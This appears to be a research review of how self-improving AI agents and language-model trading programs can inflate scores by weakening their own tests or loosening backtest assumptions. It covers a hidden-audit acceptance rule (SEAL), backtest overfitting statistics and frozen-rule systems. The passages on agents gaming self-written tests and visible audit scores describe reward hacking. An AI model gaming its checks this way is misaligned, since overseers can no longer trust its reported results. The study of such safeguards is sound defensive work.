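The most detailed comparison uses Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5. Guo and colleagues compared six acceptance rules:

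- **No protection:** every candidate replaces the previous version.
- **Tighten only:** the agent may strengthen its tests but not weaken them.
- **Beat a baseline:** the candidate must do better than a trivial policy on a check that the agent writes.
- **Self-test rollback:** a gate based on the agent's own tests decides whether to accept the candidate. If it fails, the system keeps the previous policy and tests.
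- **SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop):** a hidden audit, which the agent cannot write or read, decides whether to accept the candidate.
- **Revealed audit:** the same audit decides, but the agent sees its scores.

SEAL plays both the current policy and the candidate in a fixed set of hidden games, separate from those that measure the true objective. If b is the current policy's average score and c the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

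c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|).

Here δ is a minimum allowance for a drop in the score, and ρ sets an allowance proportional to the current score. Suppose δ is 1, ρ is 10% and the current policy scores 20. A candidate must then score at least 18. If it fails, the system restores the old policy and tests, and tells the agent only that the candidate was rejected.

The allowance stops SEAL from rejecting a candidate over a small chance difference. But each accepted candidate becomes the new standard, so SEAL guards against large drops better than against a series of small ones. With these invented settings, ten successive drops of the full allowance could take the score from 20 to about 6.6.

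The table gives the average true score over three runs.

| Model | No protection | Tighten only | Beat a baseline | Self-test rollback | SEAL | Revealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
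| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no protection. If each model had been equally likely to do better or worse with SEAL, all six would do better once in 64 times. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Doubao's three SEAL runs differed by as much as 52 points and its three unprotected runs by about 36, so its averages of 35.1 with SEAL and 19.1 without it are very rough.

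Four models scored lower under the tighten-only rule than with no protection, although GPT-5.5's scores were close (7.2 against 7.4). If visible weakening of the tests had been the main problem, forbidding it should have raised the true scores fairly consistently. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent can make its tests stricter in situations that rarely occur in the real game. The results give reason to doubt that the rule helps, but with three runs per model they are too noisy to show that it does harm.

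Revealing the audit's scores left the average unchanged for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and lowered it for the other five models, by a large amount for Doubao and GPT-5.5 but fairly little for the other three. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy is an important part of SEAL, since a visible score becomes another target. Even with its scores revealed, the audit gave better results than no protection for five of the six models, which suggests that an external test can help even when it is not fully secret. Each acceptance decision also reveals a little about the audit, so it becomes less effective with repeated use.

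They also compared SEAL with no protection in three other games, using four models. SEAL did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where the policies finished at the minimum score of −21 with or without SEAL. Some gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In MsPacman, for example, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 1,713 with SEAL and 1,572 without it, and its unprotected runs differed by about 3,300 points.

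#### Equal numbers of proposals

The agents in the main Breakout experiment submitted different numbers of candidates, so some may have done better because they searched more. Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which each agent submitted the same number.

| Model | No protection | Self-test rollback | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
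| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

Rollback based on the agent's own tests raised the average by 6.2 points over no protection, and replacing those tests with the hidden audit added another 1.5, so rollback accounts for about 80% of SEAL's advantage. The agents found policies of similar quality under all three rules, but without protection their last policy was on average 6.9 points worse than their best. The drop was 0.5 points with self-test rollback and 0.4 with SEAL.

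In the main experiment, by contrast, self-test rollback accounted for only about a quarter of SEAL's gain. The same four models averaged 7.5 without protection, 10.1 with rollback and 18.3 with SEAL. The smaller comparison is fairer because it equalises the number of proposals, but Guo and colleagues call it a pilot and report no ranges for its scores. SEAL beat no protection in both experiments, but the experiments differ in how much of the benefit required a test outside the agent's control.

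It is also unclear why self-test rollback helped. The agents' tests may have identified some of the bad candidates, or any rejection may have helped by giving the agent fewer chances to overwrite a good policy. A rule that rejected the same number of candidates at random would separate these explanations, but none of the six rules does this.

The pilot also fits poorly with the study's conclusion that weaker agents tend to damage good policies while stronger ones are more stable. Without protection, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points from its best policy and MiniMax-M2.7 lost 2.3, although MiniMax's best policy scored only 3.6 and so had less room to fall.

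#### The limit on evidence the agent can see

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an agent's own evidence may not be enough. Their argument applies to any gate that accepts or rejects candidates using only evidence the agent can see, such as its code, test results and notes. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a candidate that is no worse than the current policy, and β the probability that it accepts one that is worse.

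Write P₊ for the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the candidate is no worse, and P₋ for its distribution when the candidate is worse. The total variation distance, TV(P₊, P₋), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad candidates produce identical evidence, and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart. Then

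α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

The reason is short. Let E be the set of evidence on which the gate accepts. The gate rejects a good candidate with probability α = 1 − P₊(E) and accepts a bad one with probability β = P₋(E). Adding these gives

α + β = 1 − [P₊(E) − P₋(E)].

The difference in brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance, which gives the inequality.

Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes the agent's tests, which 95% of good candidates and 90% of bad ones do. The total variation distance is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. A gate that accepts every passing candidate rejects 5% of the good ones and accepts 90% of the bad ones. A stricter gate could reject more of the bad ones, but only by also rejecting a similar additional share of the good ones. Asking the agent to examine the same evidence more carefully cannot lower this limit.

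The theorem shows that when an agent's own tests fail to separate good candidates from bad ones, a better gate needs evidence from another source. But those tests can be informative, and a gate that uses them can then work well. The inequality does not give the size of the distance in practice, and Guo and colleagues did not measure it for their agents, so the theorem does not show that self-written tests had to fail in their experiments.

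That evidence must also relate to the true objective. In one longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted a candidate that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL rejected all 19 later candidates because their audit scores were far below 14.2. The audit prevented a larger loss, but it left SEAL with the worse of the two policies it had accepted.

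## How loosened assumptions inflate trading results

A backtest depends on prices and on assumptions about what each trade costs, which shares the strategy may buy, which years to simulate and what a trader would have known each day. These assumptions constrain the search, so a program that can change them can report a better result without finding a better strategy.

### Simulated profit and the Sharpe ratio

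The simplest score for a strategy is its simulated profit. Investors often prefer the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average excess return by the standard deviation of those returns. The excess return is what the strategy earns above a safe asset such as a government note. If μ is the average excess return per period, σ is its standard deviation and a year has q periods, the annual Sharpe ratio is

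SR = (μ/σ)√q.

The strategy in the earlier borrowing example had a simulated return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, so its simulated Sharpe ratio was 0.4. Its true average return was 2%, which gives a true ratio of 0.1. If debt bears no interest, borrowing multiplies the average return and the volatility by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Raising the borrowing cap would therefore improve a program's score if it were scored on profit, but not if it were scored on the Sharpe ratio.

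The firm wants future profit at a risk it can bear, but both scores describe a simulated past. Even a perfectly realistic simulation is only a sample. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) starts from a standard result for independent, normally distributed returns. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its estimate from y years of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. With one year of data, roughly one such strategy in six will show a ratio above 1. The ratio can also understate risk when returns are lopsided, as when a strategy makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss.

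Profit may also come from owning shares while the market rises. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six language models as stock traders in 91 simulated runs across three periods in the US market. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth shares accounted for 78% of the return. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond those exposures, though a single year of trading is a short sample for detecting one.

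### What a search can adjust

A program that searches for strategies may be able to loosen any of the following constraints.

| Constraint | How to loosen it | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Raise the cap | Larger positions multiply simulated profit |
| Maximum loss | Permit a deeper fall in the account | Riskier strategies with higher average returns now pass |
| Minimum number of trades | Accept strategies that trade rarely | Small samples produce more extreme averages |
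| Assumed costs | Lower the fees or the gap between buying and selling prices | Each trade keeps more of its simulated gain |
| Tradeable universe | Choose the assets with hindsight | The list leaves out companies that failed or shrank |
| Date window | Move or shorten the test | The test skips bad periods, and luck plays a larger part in short ones |
| What counts as known | Give the strategy information before it was public | The strategy trades before the price reacts |

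Costs matter most to strategies that trade often. Suppose a strategy gains 0.05% on each trade before costs, stakes the whole account each time and makes 1,000 trades a year. With costs set to zero, the backtest shows a profit of about 50%, ignoring compounding. If each trade costs 0.06%, the strategy loses about 10%. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a milder real example. When other researchers reproduced TradingAgents, a system in which several language-model agents share the work of a trading desk, its Sharpe ratio on five stocks over one year was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

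Wang's simulations, which used 56 companies that are large today, show how much the choice of assets can matter. A portfolio holding equal amounts of their shares returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies would still be large in 2026. Equal weighting may explain part of the gap, but in 2026 the same portfolio returned 11.4%, slightly less than the index fund's 12.1%.

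A rule for choosing assets can also use hindsight in a less obvious way. FinCon, another language-model trading system, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined, so a company's eligibility depended partly on how much coverage it received during the test period. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how this affected FinCon's returns.

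A backtest can inflate results by letting the simulated trader act on news before it is published. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a share for one day after a headline reports good results or a raised outlook, and bet against it after bad results or a lowered outlook. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. They pair a headline published at 16:05 with that day's closing price, set at 16:00, so the simulated trader can buy at a price from before the news.

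| | Matched by calendar date | Matched by publication time |
|---|---|---|
| Trades begin at | The same day's close | The next opening |
| Average gain per trade | 0.320% | −0.067% |
| Average gain on 178 headlines published after the close | 1.030% | −0.083% |

The late headlines account for more than all of the rule's apparent profit. Wang changed both when the rule saw a headline and when it traded, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. A valid backtest needs both changes, because a trader cannot buy at a close that has already happened.

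A language model's training data can also leak future information into a backtest. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. For dates after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero, so a backtest on 2022 would have partly tested the model's memory.

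Assuming the wrong trading costs, choosing assets with hindsight or using news before its release distorts a backtest, however many years it covers. A low minimum number of trades or a short date window gives luck more influence over which strategy wins. Statistical methods can estimate and correct for luck, but not for a false assumption about costs.

### The minimum number of trades

Suppose the trading program tests 100 strategies, none of which has any edge, and reports only the highest estimated Sharpe ratio per trade (the average gain per trade divided by the standard deviation of those gains). If each strategy makes n trades, its estimated ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n.

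Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the expected highest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

E_N ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 100 strategies, E_N is about 2.5, so the best per-trade Sharpe ratio is about 2.5/√n.

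| Trades per strategy | Expected best Sharpe ratio per trade |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.79 |

The program might also test a strategy with a real edge, a true ratio of 0.3 per trade, that makes 120 trades in the backtest. If the program requires at least 120 trades, this strategy will probably beat the luckiest of the 100 worthless ones, whose measured ratio will average about 0.23. If the program lowers the minimum to 10, and the worthless strategies trade only ten times each, the luckiest will average about 0.79, and the real strategy will almost always lose. The program will then have raised its winning score by selecting a strategy with hardly any evidence behind it.

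These figures are approximate because they assume that the strategies are independent and that the gains follow a normal distribution. Similar strategies would produce a lower maximum. However, with only ten trades, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, which makes extreme ratios more common than the formula implies.

The effect of lowering the minimum number of trades also depends on whether the program uses a per-trade or an annual Sharpe ratio. Over a four-year backtest, a strategy with 120 trades makes 30 a year, so its annual ratio is its per-trade ratio multiplied by √30. A strategy with ten trades makes 2.5 a year, so the multiplier is √2.5. In both cases, the best of 100 worthless strategies has an expected annual ratio of about 1.25. Lowering the minimum therefore does little to raise the best annual ratio, apart from the extra error in very small samples, but shortening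 the backtest still raises it. The expected best is about 1.1 over five years, 2.5 over one year and 3.5 over six months.

### Backtest overfitting

Backtest overfitting means fitting a strategy to chance patterns in past prices that will not recur. A search can overfit by trying enough variants, even if it loosens no constraints. If a program submits 100 worthless strategies to a statistical test that wrongly passes one in 20, five will pass on average.

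Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built an online tool to demonstrate the problem. It generates random returns and searches for the best days of the month to hold or bet against the imaginary asset. After a few hundred attempts, it finds strategies that would have been highly profitable, though the data contain nothing to predict. The strategies do badly on new random data.

More data allow more attempts. Bailey and colleagues calculate how long a backtest must be to keep the best of N worthless strategies from reaching a given annual Sharpe ratio S on average:

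minimum length in years ≈ (E_N / S)².

With five years of data and S set at 1, the limit is 45 independent strategies. A program that tries more is likely to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of at least 1. Variants of a single idea each count as less than one strategy toward the limit because their results are correlated.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a way to estimate how far a particular selection process can be trusted. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the strategy that scores best on the selection data ranks below the median of all candidates on other data. If rankings on the selection data don't predict rankings on other data, this probability is about a half.

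The method splits the history into blocks and uses every block both to select a strategy and to check it. With four blocks, A to D, the program finds the best strategy on A and B and looks up its rank on C and D. It then swaps the two pairs, and repeats the process for all six ways of choosing two blocks from four. If the winner ranks below the median on the checking blocks in three of the six splits, the estimated probability is 50%. Real applications use more blocks, which gives many more splits.

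This method avoids relying on a single holdout, a stretch of data kept back for a final test. One holdout may suit a bad strategy by chance, and experienced researchers often know how markets behaved in that period. But a low probability of overfitting does not show that the winner makes money. Xu and colleagues stress that the method counts how often the winner falls below the median, and the median strategy may make money or lose heavily. If the program has set trading costs to zero, every candidate benefits in every block, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

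### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, developed a test that makes the required Sharpe ratio depend on the size of the search. It also corrects for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The test first calculates a bar, SR₀, the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = √V × E_N.

N is the number of independent trials, and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials. The bar rises as the program tries more strategies and as their Sharpe ratios vary more. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, plots the expected maximum and shows both effects.

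The Deflated Sharpe Ratio (DSR) compares the winner with this bar:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + ((k − 1)/4)·SR²)].

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period or per trade, T is the number of returns used to estimate it, and Z turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The skewness s measures how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis k measures how common extreme returns are. A normal distribution has s = 0 and k = 3. Occasional large losses make s negative and k large, which increases the denominator and, if SR is above the bar, lowers the probability towards 50%.

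Suppose the program's winner has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 per trade over 120 trades, with normally distributed gains. Suppose also that the ratios across trials have a standard deviation of 0.091, about what luck would produce. Whether luck could explain the winner's ratio then depends on how many trials the program ran.

| Independent trials | Bar SR₀ | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 95% |
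| 100 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 51% |

The strategy looks almost certain to have an edge if it was the only one tried, but as the best of 100 it falls well short of the 95% that researchers commonly require. A program that tried 100 strategies but recorded only ten would report 95% for the same strategy. Leaving out trials may also distort the estimate of V. If the program leaves out its worst results, the remaining ratios vary less and the threshold falls further.

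When a search can change its own assumptions, those changes count as trials. An analyst who tests 20 strategies over five date windows and keeps the best combination has chosen among 100 results, although many of them are closely related. Xu and colleagues give the example of a language-model trader with four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. If researchers run each configuration five times and choose the one with the best average, they have chosen among 12 results, but if they keep the best single run, they have chosen among 60 and also selected for luck.

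Researchers can log these choices from the start, but they can't reconstruct unrecorded ones afterwards. Even with a complete log, they must judge how many trials were effectively independent. Counting 100 near-copies as 100 independent trials makes the DSR too strict. The DSR also doesn't test whether the returns were achievable, so a strategy that trades on the next day's news can pass it easily.

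### Audits of language-model trading papers

Three reviews from 2026 count how often published research on language-model traders deals with these problems. The most detailed, Zhang's *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), covers 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses before coding began.

| Practice in the main trading test | Papers out of 75 |
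|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 38 |
| Deducted a flat rate | 30 |
| Modelled costs from market data | 7 |
| Gave too little information to tell whether the test came after the model's training data ended | 29 |
| Reported the number of candidates searched, or adjusted for it | 17 |
| Combined costs, a control for model memory and a reported trial count | 5 |

Among the 69 papers that stated a test window, the median was 12 months, and 18 papers used six months or less. Over a 12-month test, the best of about 25 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.0. This is also the median among the 13 papers that gave a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion. A ratio of 2 therefore establishes little without the test window and the number of strategies tried. The match doesn't show that these papers' strategies were lucky, because their test windows varied and few papers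 disclosed how many strategies they tried.

Zhang reports that 50 of 51 papers whose tests might overlap the model's training data lacked any control for that overlap. The share is high partly because Zhang's group excludes every paper known to have tested after the training data ended. Of all 75 papers, 54 (72%) either ignored the problem or only acknowledged it.

The papers reported their trials better than Zhang had predicted. Thirty gave a count or an adjusted result, but 13 of those had only counted repeated runs of one configuration. Such runs show only how much a model's random choices affect the result, so readers still can't tell how many other configurations the researchers rejected.

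Language models coded the papers. A script confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the relevant paper, which guards against invented quotations but not against misjudged ones. A second coder checked 18 papers and agreed with the first on 89% to 100% of them, depending on the field. The papers come from one curated collection, and Zhang builds and sells research tools in this area, including a program that searches under frozen rules. Others can check the counts against the published codes and quotations.

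Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers, chosen to cover different designs rather than to represent the field. Trading costs were relevant to 14 of them. Seven of those disclosed something about costs or the assumptions behind them, the other seven disclosed nothing relevant, and none met the full reporting standard. The reviewers found no disclosure in 11 of 16 papers about what the model might have memorised from the test period, and no paper that had applied the DSR, estimated the probability of overfitting or made any similar correction. FinMem, one of the trading systems in the sample, selected its risk setting by the highest return during the test itself, which its five repeated trials could not correct for.

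*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat better picture. Among 80 systems that traded in backtests, simulations or live markets, 47 reported trading costs, 50 separated their data by time and 48 described how they chose assets or handled companies that disappeared. But only 1 of the 19 systems found in the first literature search reported costs, compared with 46 of the 61 found in a later one. Xia and colleagues searched different databases for the two groups and checked the coding of the first more thoroughly, so the difference may not mean that practice improved.

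The three reviews cover overlapping literature, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also measure what papers reported, not how stricter assumptions would have changed the returns. Zhang could not detect a link between omitting costs and reported Sharpe ratios, because only two of the 13 papers with a usable ratio had left costs out. Missing costs also do not show that researchers loosened a constraint to get a better score, since many may never have imposed one.

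### JPMorgan's change of risk model

The best-documented case of a loosened limit in live trading involves people. In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare funds, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank limited the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days.

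In January the unit exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. According to the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month it adopted a new model for calculating the unit's VaR. This halved the reported figure from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without making the positions any safer.

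Staff had begun work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, and the traders thought the old one overstated their risk. But the breach created pressure to approve the new model quickly, and the model contained a serious mistake. JPMorgan's task force reported in 2013 that one step of the calculation divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what it should have been, which made the portfolio look less volatile.

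The Senate report concluded that the lower figure allowed the unit to take on more risk. On May 10, 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to a 2013 order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The bank withdrew the new model that day and returned to the old one. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion. The model change was not their only cause, because managers also let the portfolio keep breaching other risk limits that still applied.

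The case shows that a trading organisation under pressure from a limit may adopt a more lenient measurement, and that its staff may sincerely believe the new measurement is better. People made all the decisions, so the case is not evidence about what an algorithm would do.

No official report or published study appears to describe an automated trader that loosened its own risk limits while trading real money. Without records of who changed the limit and when, stories of such events are only anecdotes. Wang's simulations offer some evidence that language-model traders follow limits they are given. When a prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks was 30.3 percentage points lower on average, and lower in all six pairs of runs. But the model could only submit orders and could not rewrite the limits that the simulator enforced on them, so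 the experiment could not show whether it would have rewritten them for a higher return.

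## Trading research under frozen rules

Loosened assumptions can inflate trading results. One remedy is to fix the assumptions before the search starts and prevent the program from changing them. Two preprints from 2026, each by a single independent researcher, describe systems that do this. In both, a language model proposes trading strategies, and separate code that the model cannot change decides which ones to accept. Neither researcher ran the same search with rules the model could edit, so the preprints do not measure the effect of freezing the rules.

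### A search that records every trial

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) built a system in which the model assembles strategies from an approved list of market signals and portfolio rules. The model writes no code, and the list contains no signal that uses future prices. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio requires a higher score after more trials. Because the system records every strategy it tests, the calculation can use the true number of trials instead of the researcher's estimate.

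OpenAI's GPT-4.1 searched for trading strategies using US share prices from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay held back the data from 2022 to 2025 for testing. At any time, a strategy could trade only the 200 most heavily traded shares. The simulated trading costs included commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of large orders on the price, and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them.

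After 102 recorded trials, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the search data, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. Luck alone would produce a best ratio of about 1.21 on average in a search of that size. The strategy's deflated score was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On the holdout, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% in four years, while holding the shares earned 40.8%.

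The 95% confidence interval for the holdout ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so a moderate edge is still possible. The estimated probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, too low to serve as a warning, because the strategy kept its high rank among candidates that mostly lost money.

A search by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also found nothing that passed. Five shorter searches by GPT-4.1 are harder to interpret. All five settled on the same family of strategies, and the winning strategies earned 26% to 33% on the holdout, yet none had a deflated score above 0.29. They may have gained from a rising market, since holding the shares earned more. But the test could also reject a strategy with a real but modest edge. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of holdout data before it can be clearly distinguished from zero.

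The tests do not reject every strategy. On 39 exchange-traded funds with a nine-year holdout, the confidence intervals excluded zero both for holding an S&P 500 fund and for holding all 39 funds in equal amounts. The model's best strategy for these funds lost 21%. Gençay also tested his own trading system on gold. It had gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, when holding gold returned 257%.

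### A planted leak

To test whether statistics alone could catch a strategy that used future information, Gençay planted one that traded on the next day's returns. The model could not have built this strategy from the approved list. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the search data and 51.5 on the holdout, and its deflated score was a perfect 1.00.

The deflated test cannot detect such a leak, and the holdout did not help either, because the strategy had access to the next day's returns there too. Anyone would distrust a ratio above 30, but a smaller leak could produce a believable one. Gençay's protection against leaks is the approved list, which works only if the people who wrote it excluded every signal that uses future data.

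### Changing the assumptions by hand

Gençay also reran three classic strategies under different assumptions. Momentum buys shares that have recently risen, reversal buys shares that have recently fallen, and the third buys shares with steady prices. Each also bets against shares of the opposite kind. The table gives the highest deflated score among the three.

| Setting | Best strategy | Deflated score |
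|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 200 most-traded shares | Reversal | 0.25 |
| Costs halved | Reversal | 0.46 |
| Costs doubled | Momentum | 0.14 |
| 100 most-traded shares | Momentum | 0.62 |
| 300 most-traded shares | Reversal | 0.25 |

At baseline, a randomly weighted portfolio scored 0.32, higher than any of the three strategies. Halving the assumed costs nearly doubled the best score without improving how the strategies picked shares. A program free to choose its own setting would have picked the 100-share universe and reported 0.62 instead of 0.25, unless it counted the other settings as trials.

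No setting brought an active strategy up to 0.95. But Gençay changed one assumption at a time and by moderate amounts, while an optimiser could combine changes or set costs to zero. The narrower universe of 100 shares is also not clearly a false assumption, since momentum among those shares had a holdout Sharpe ratio of 0.71.

### Frozen contracts and one-use holdouts

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes an open-source program called Autonomous Quant Researcher. In the current version, the model fills in a form with an entry time, a condition on earlier prices and one of two types of options trade. An earlier version let the model write Python code, which Zhang had to run in a sandbox.

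Before the first result, the program computes a hash of the campaign's rules, including its costs, trial budget, data and acceptance tests. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. Anyone who alters a rule has to start a new campaign.

Candidates go through three stages on successive periods of data: discovery, validation and a final holdout. They must pass every test at each stage, so a high score on one test cannot make up for failing another. At most three candidates reach validation. The program can open the holdout only once. It writes a permanent receipt before it reads the data, so the holdout counts as used even if the program then crashes.

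The model must also have no other way to get the holdout data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) assembled its holdout only after the agent had finished searching. It warns that an agent with internet access could download or construct such data itself.

A researcher who freezes the contract for one campaign can still choose easier rules for the next. Zhang's reference campaign requires at least 120 trades in discovery, while some campaigns with shorter price histories require only 40. The shorter histories reasonably justify the lower minimum, but results from fewer trades depend more on luck.

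#### A strategy that failed its holdout

In one campaign, the model proposed a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule was to sell put credit spreads on Mondays and Tuesdays that expired the same day, if they paid enough. The seller of such a spread receives a payment upfront and keeps it if the fund stays above a set price. If the fund falls below that price, the seller can lose up to the gap between the two prices that define the spread, called its width, minus the payment.

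| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Average profit per trade, % of width | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The rule passed eight of nine holdout tests and still made a small profit, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it. A program that accepted any strategy with a validation ratio above 3 would have kept it.

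Overfitting is a likely explanation, since the rule came from the model's thirteenth run. But the validation and holdout periods lasted only about six months each. If the ratios are annual, a six-month estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 from chance alone, which could explain part of the fall.

The freeze also failed in one respect. Zhang had saved the campaign's specification in a temporary location, and it was missing when he went to open the holdout. Before reading the holdout data, he reconstructed the specification and confirmed that it reproduced the discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places. The program now stores the contract with the trial records.

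#### A near miss

Another strategy sold same-day put credit spreads on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It met seven of eight conditions. The eighth required the lower bound on its average profit, estimated by resampling whole weeks of trades, to be above zero. The bound fell short by 0.0135% of the spread's width, or about seven cents on a standard contract with a width of $500. Zhang reports leaving the threshold unchanged.

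An optimiser with write access could have accepted this strategy with a tiny change to the bound. Zhang gives no holdout result for it, so it is unclear whether rejecting it avoided a loss or gave up a profit. The same trade on QQQ failed the same condition by a similar amount, but this is only weak confirmation because the same market shocks caused both funds' worst discovery weeks.

### Errors the frozen rules missed

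Zhang lists several errors that his original tests did not catch, and the rule he adopted after each.

| Error | What happened | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Market drift taken for skill | An overnight options strategy passed every validation test, but 56% of its payoff came from the index's own movement | Remove the market's movement from each trade and test what remains |
| One-directional window | Buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise both passed discovery | Judge a condition together with its opposite |
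| Unmeasured costs | Zhang opened a holdout before he had properly measured trading costs | Measure entry costs before opening a holdout |
| Look-ahead | The only pass among 138 prediction-market hypotheses used trading volume from the period it was predicting | Do not count such results as evidence |

One of these errors showed up at a later stage, when the rules shortlisted from the one-directional window failed validation. The drift passed validation, and finding it took a separate calculation.

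Zhang changed the rules without input from the model, but did so after seeing results, which can be a warning sign. These changes make acceptance harder, though, and none of them turns an earlier failure into a pass.

Two results from about two dozen campaigns passed. One links the share of a stock's trading done off public exchanges to lower later returns. The other, that the day's losers tend to recover after market-wide crashes, came from a campaign designed to test whether price moves continue. Zhang presents both as research findings, not strategies ready to trade. Some campaigns tested fixed lists of rules without a language model, so the low success rate doesn't measure the model's ability. Zhang built the system he is evaluating, and readers have to ask him for the full campaign records.

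### Limits on live agents

The same question arises when agents place trades, where a limit may be enforced on the order itself or only stated as an instruction. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents that their company runs. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The second had 500 to 599 agents over its history, most trading simulated money at live prices. Users set risk, trade size and trading frequency with sliders, and could add written instructions.

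In the second fleet, leverage (the size of a position as a multiple of the money behind it) rose by about 0.43 with each step up on the risk slider. The agents did not adjust leverage to market conditions, and the median was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

Asking agents to think about the danger did not help. In 45% of opening trades, the agent stated how far the price could move before the platform would force the position closed. These positions were the same size as the others, and the platform forced them closed more often (5.8% against 1.2%).

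When Barton and colleagues recalculated past trades with an automatic exit after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result improved by 0.39 percentage points per position. However, none of the exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

The two fleets also handled conflicts between sliders and text differently. In the first, the frequency slider limited trading even when a user insisted on more in the text. In the second, the text routinely overrode the slider, so the slider was only advisory.

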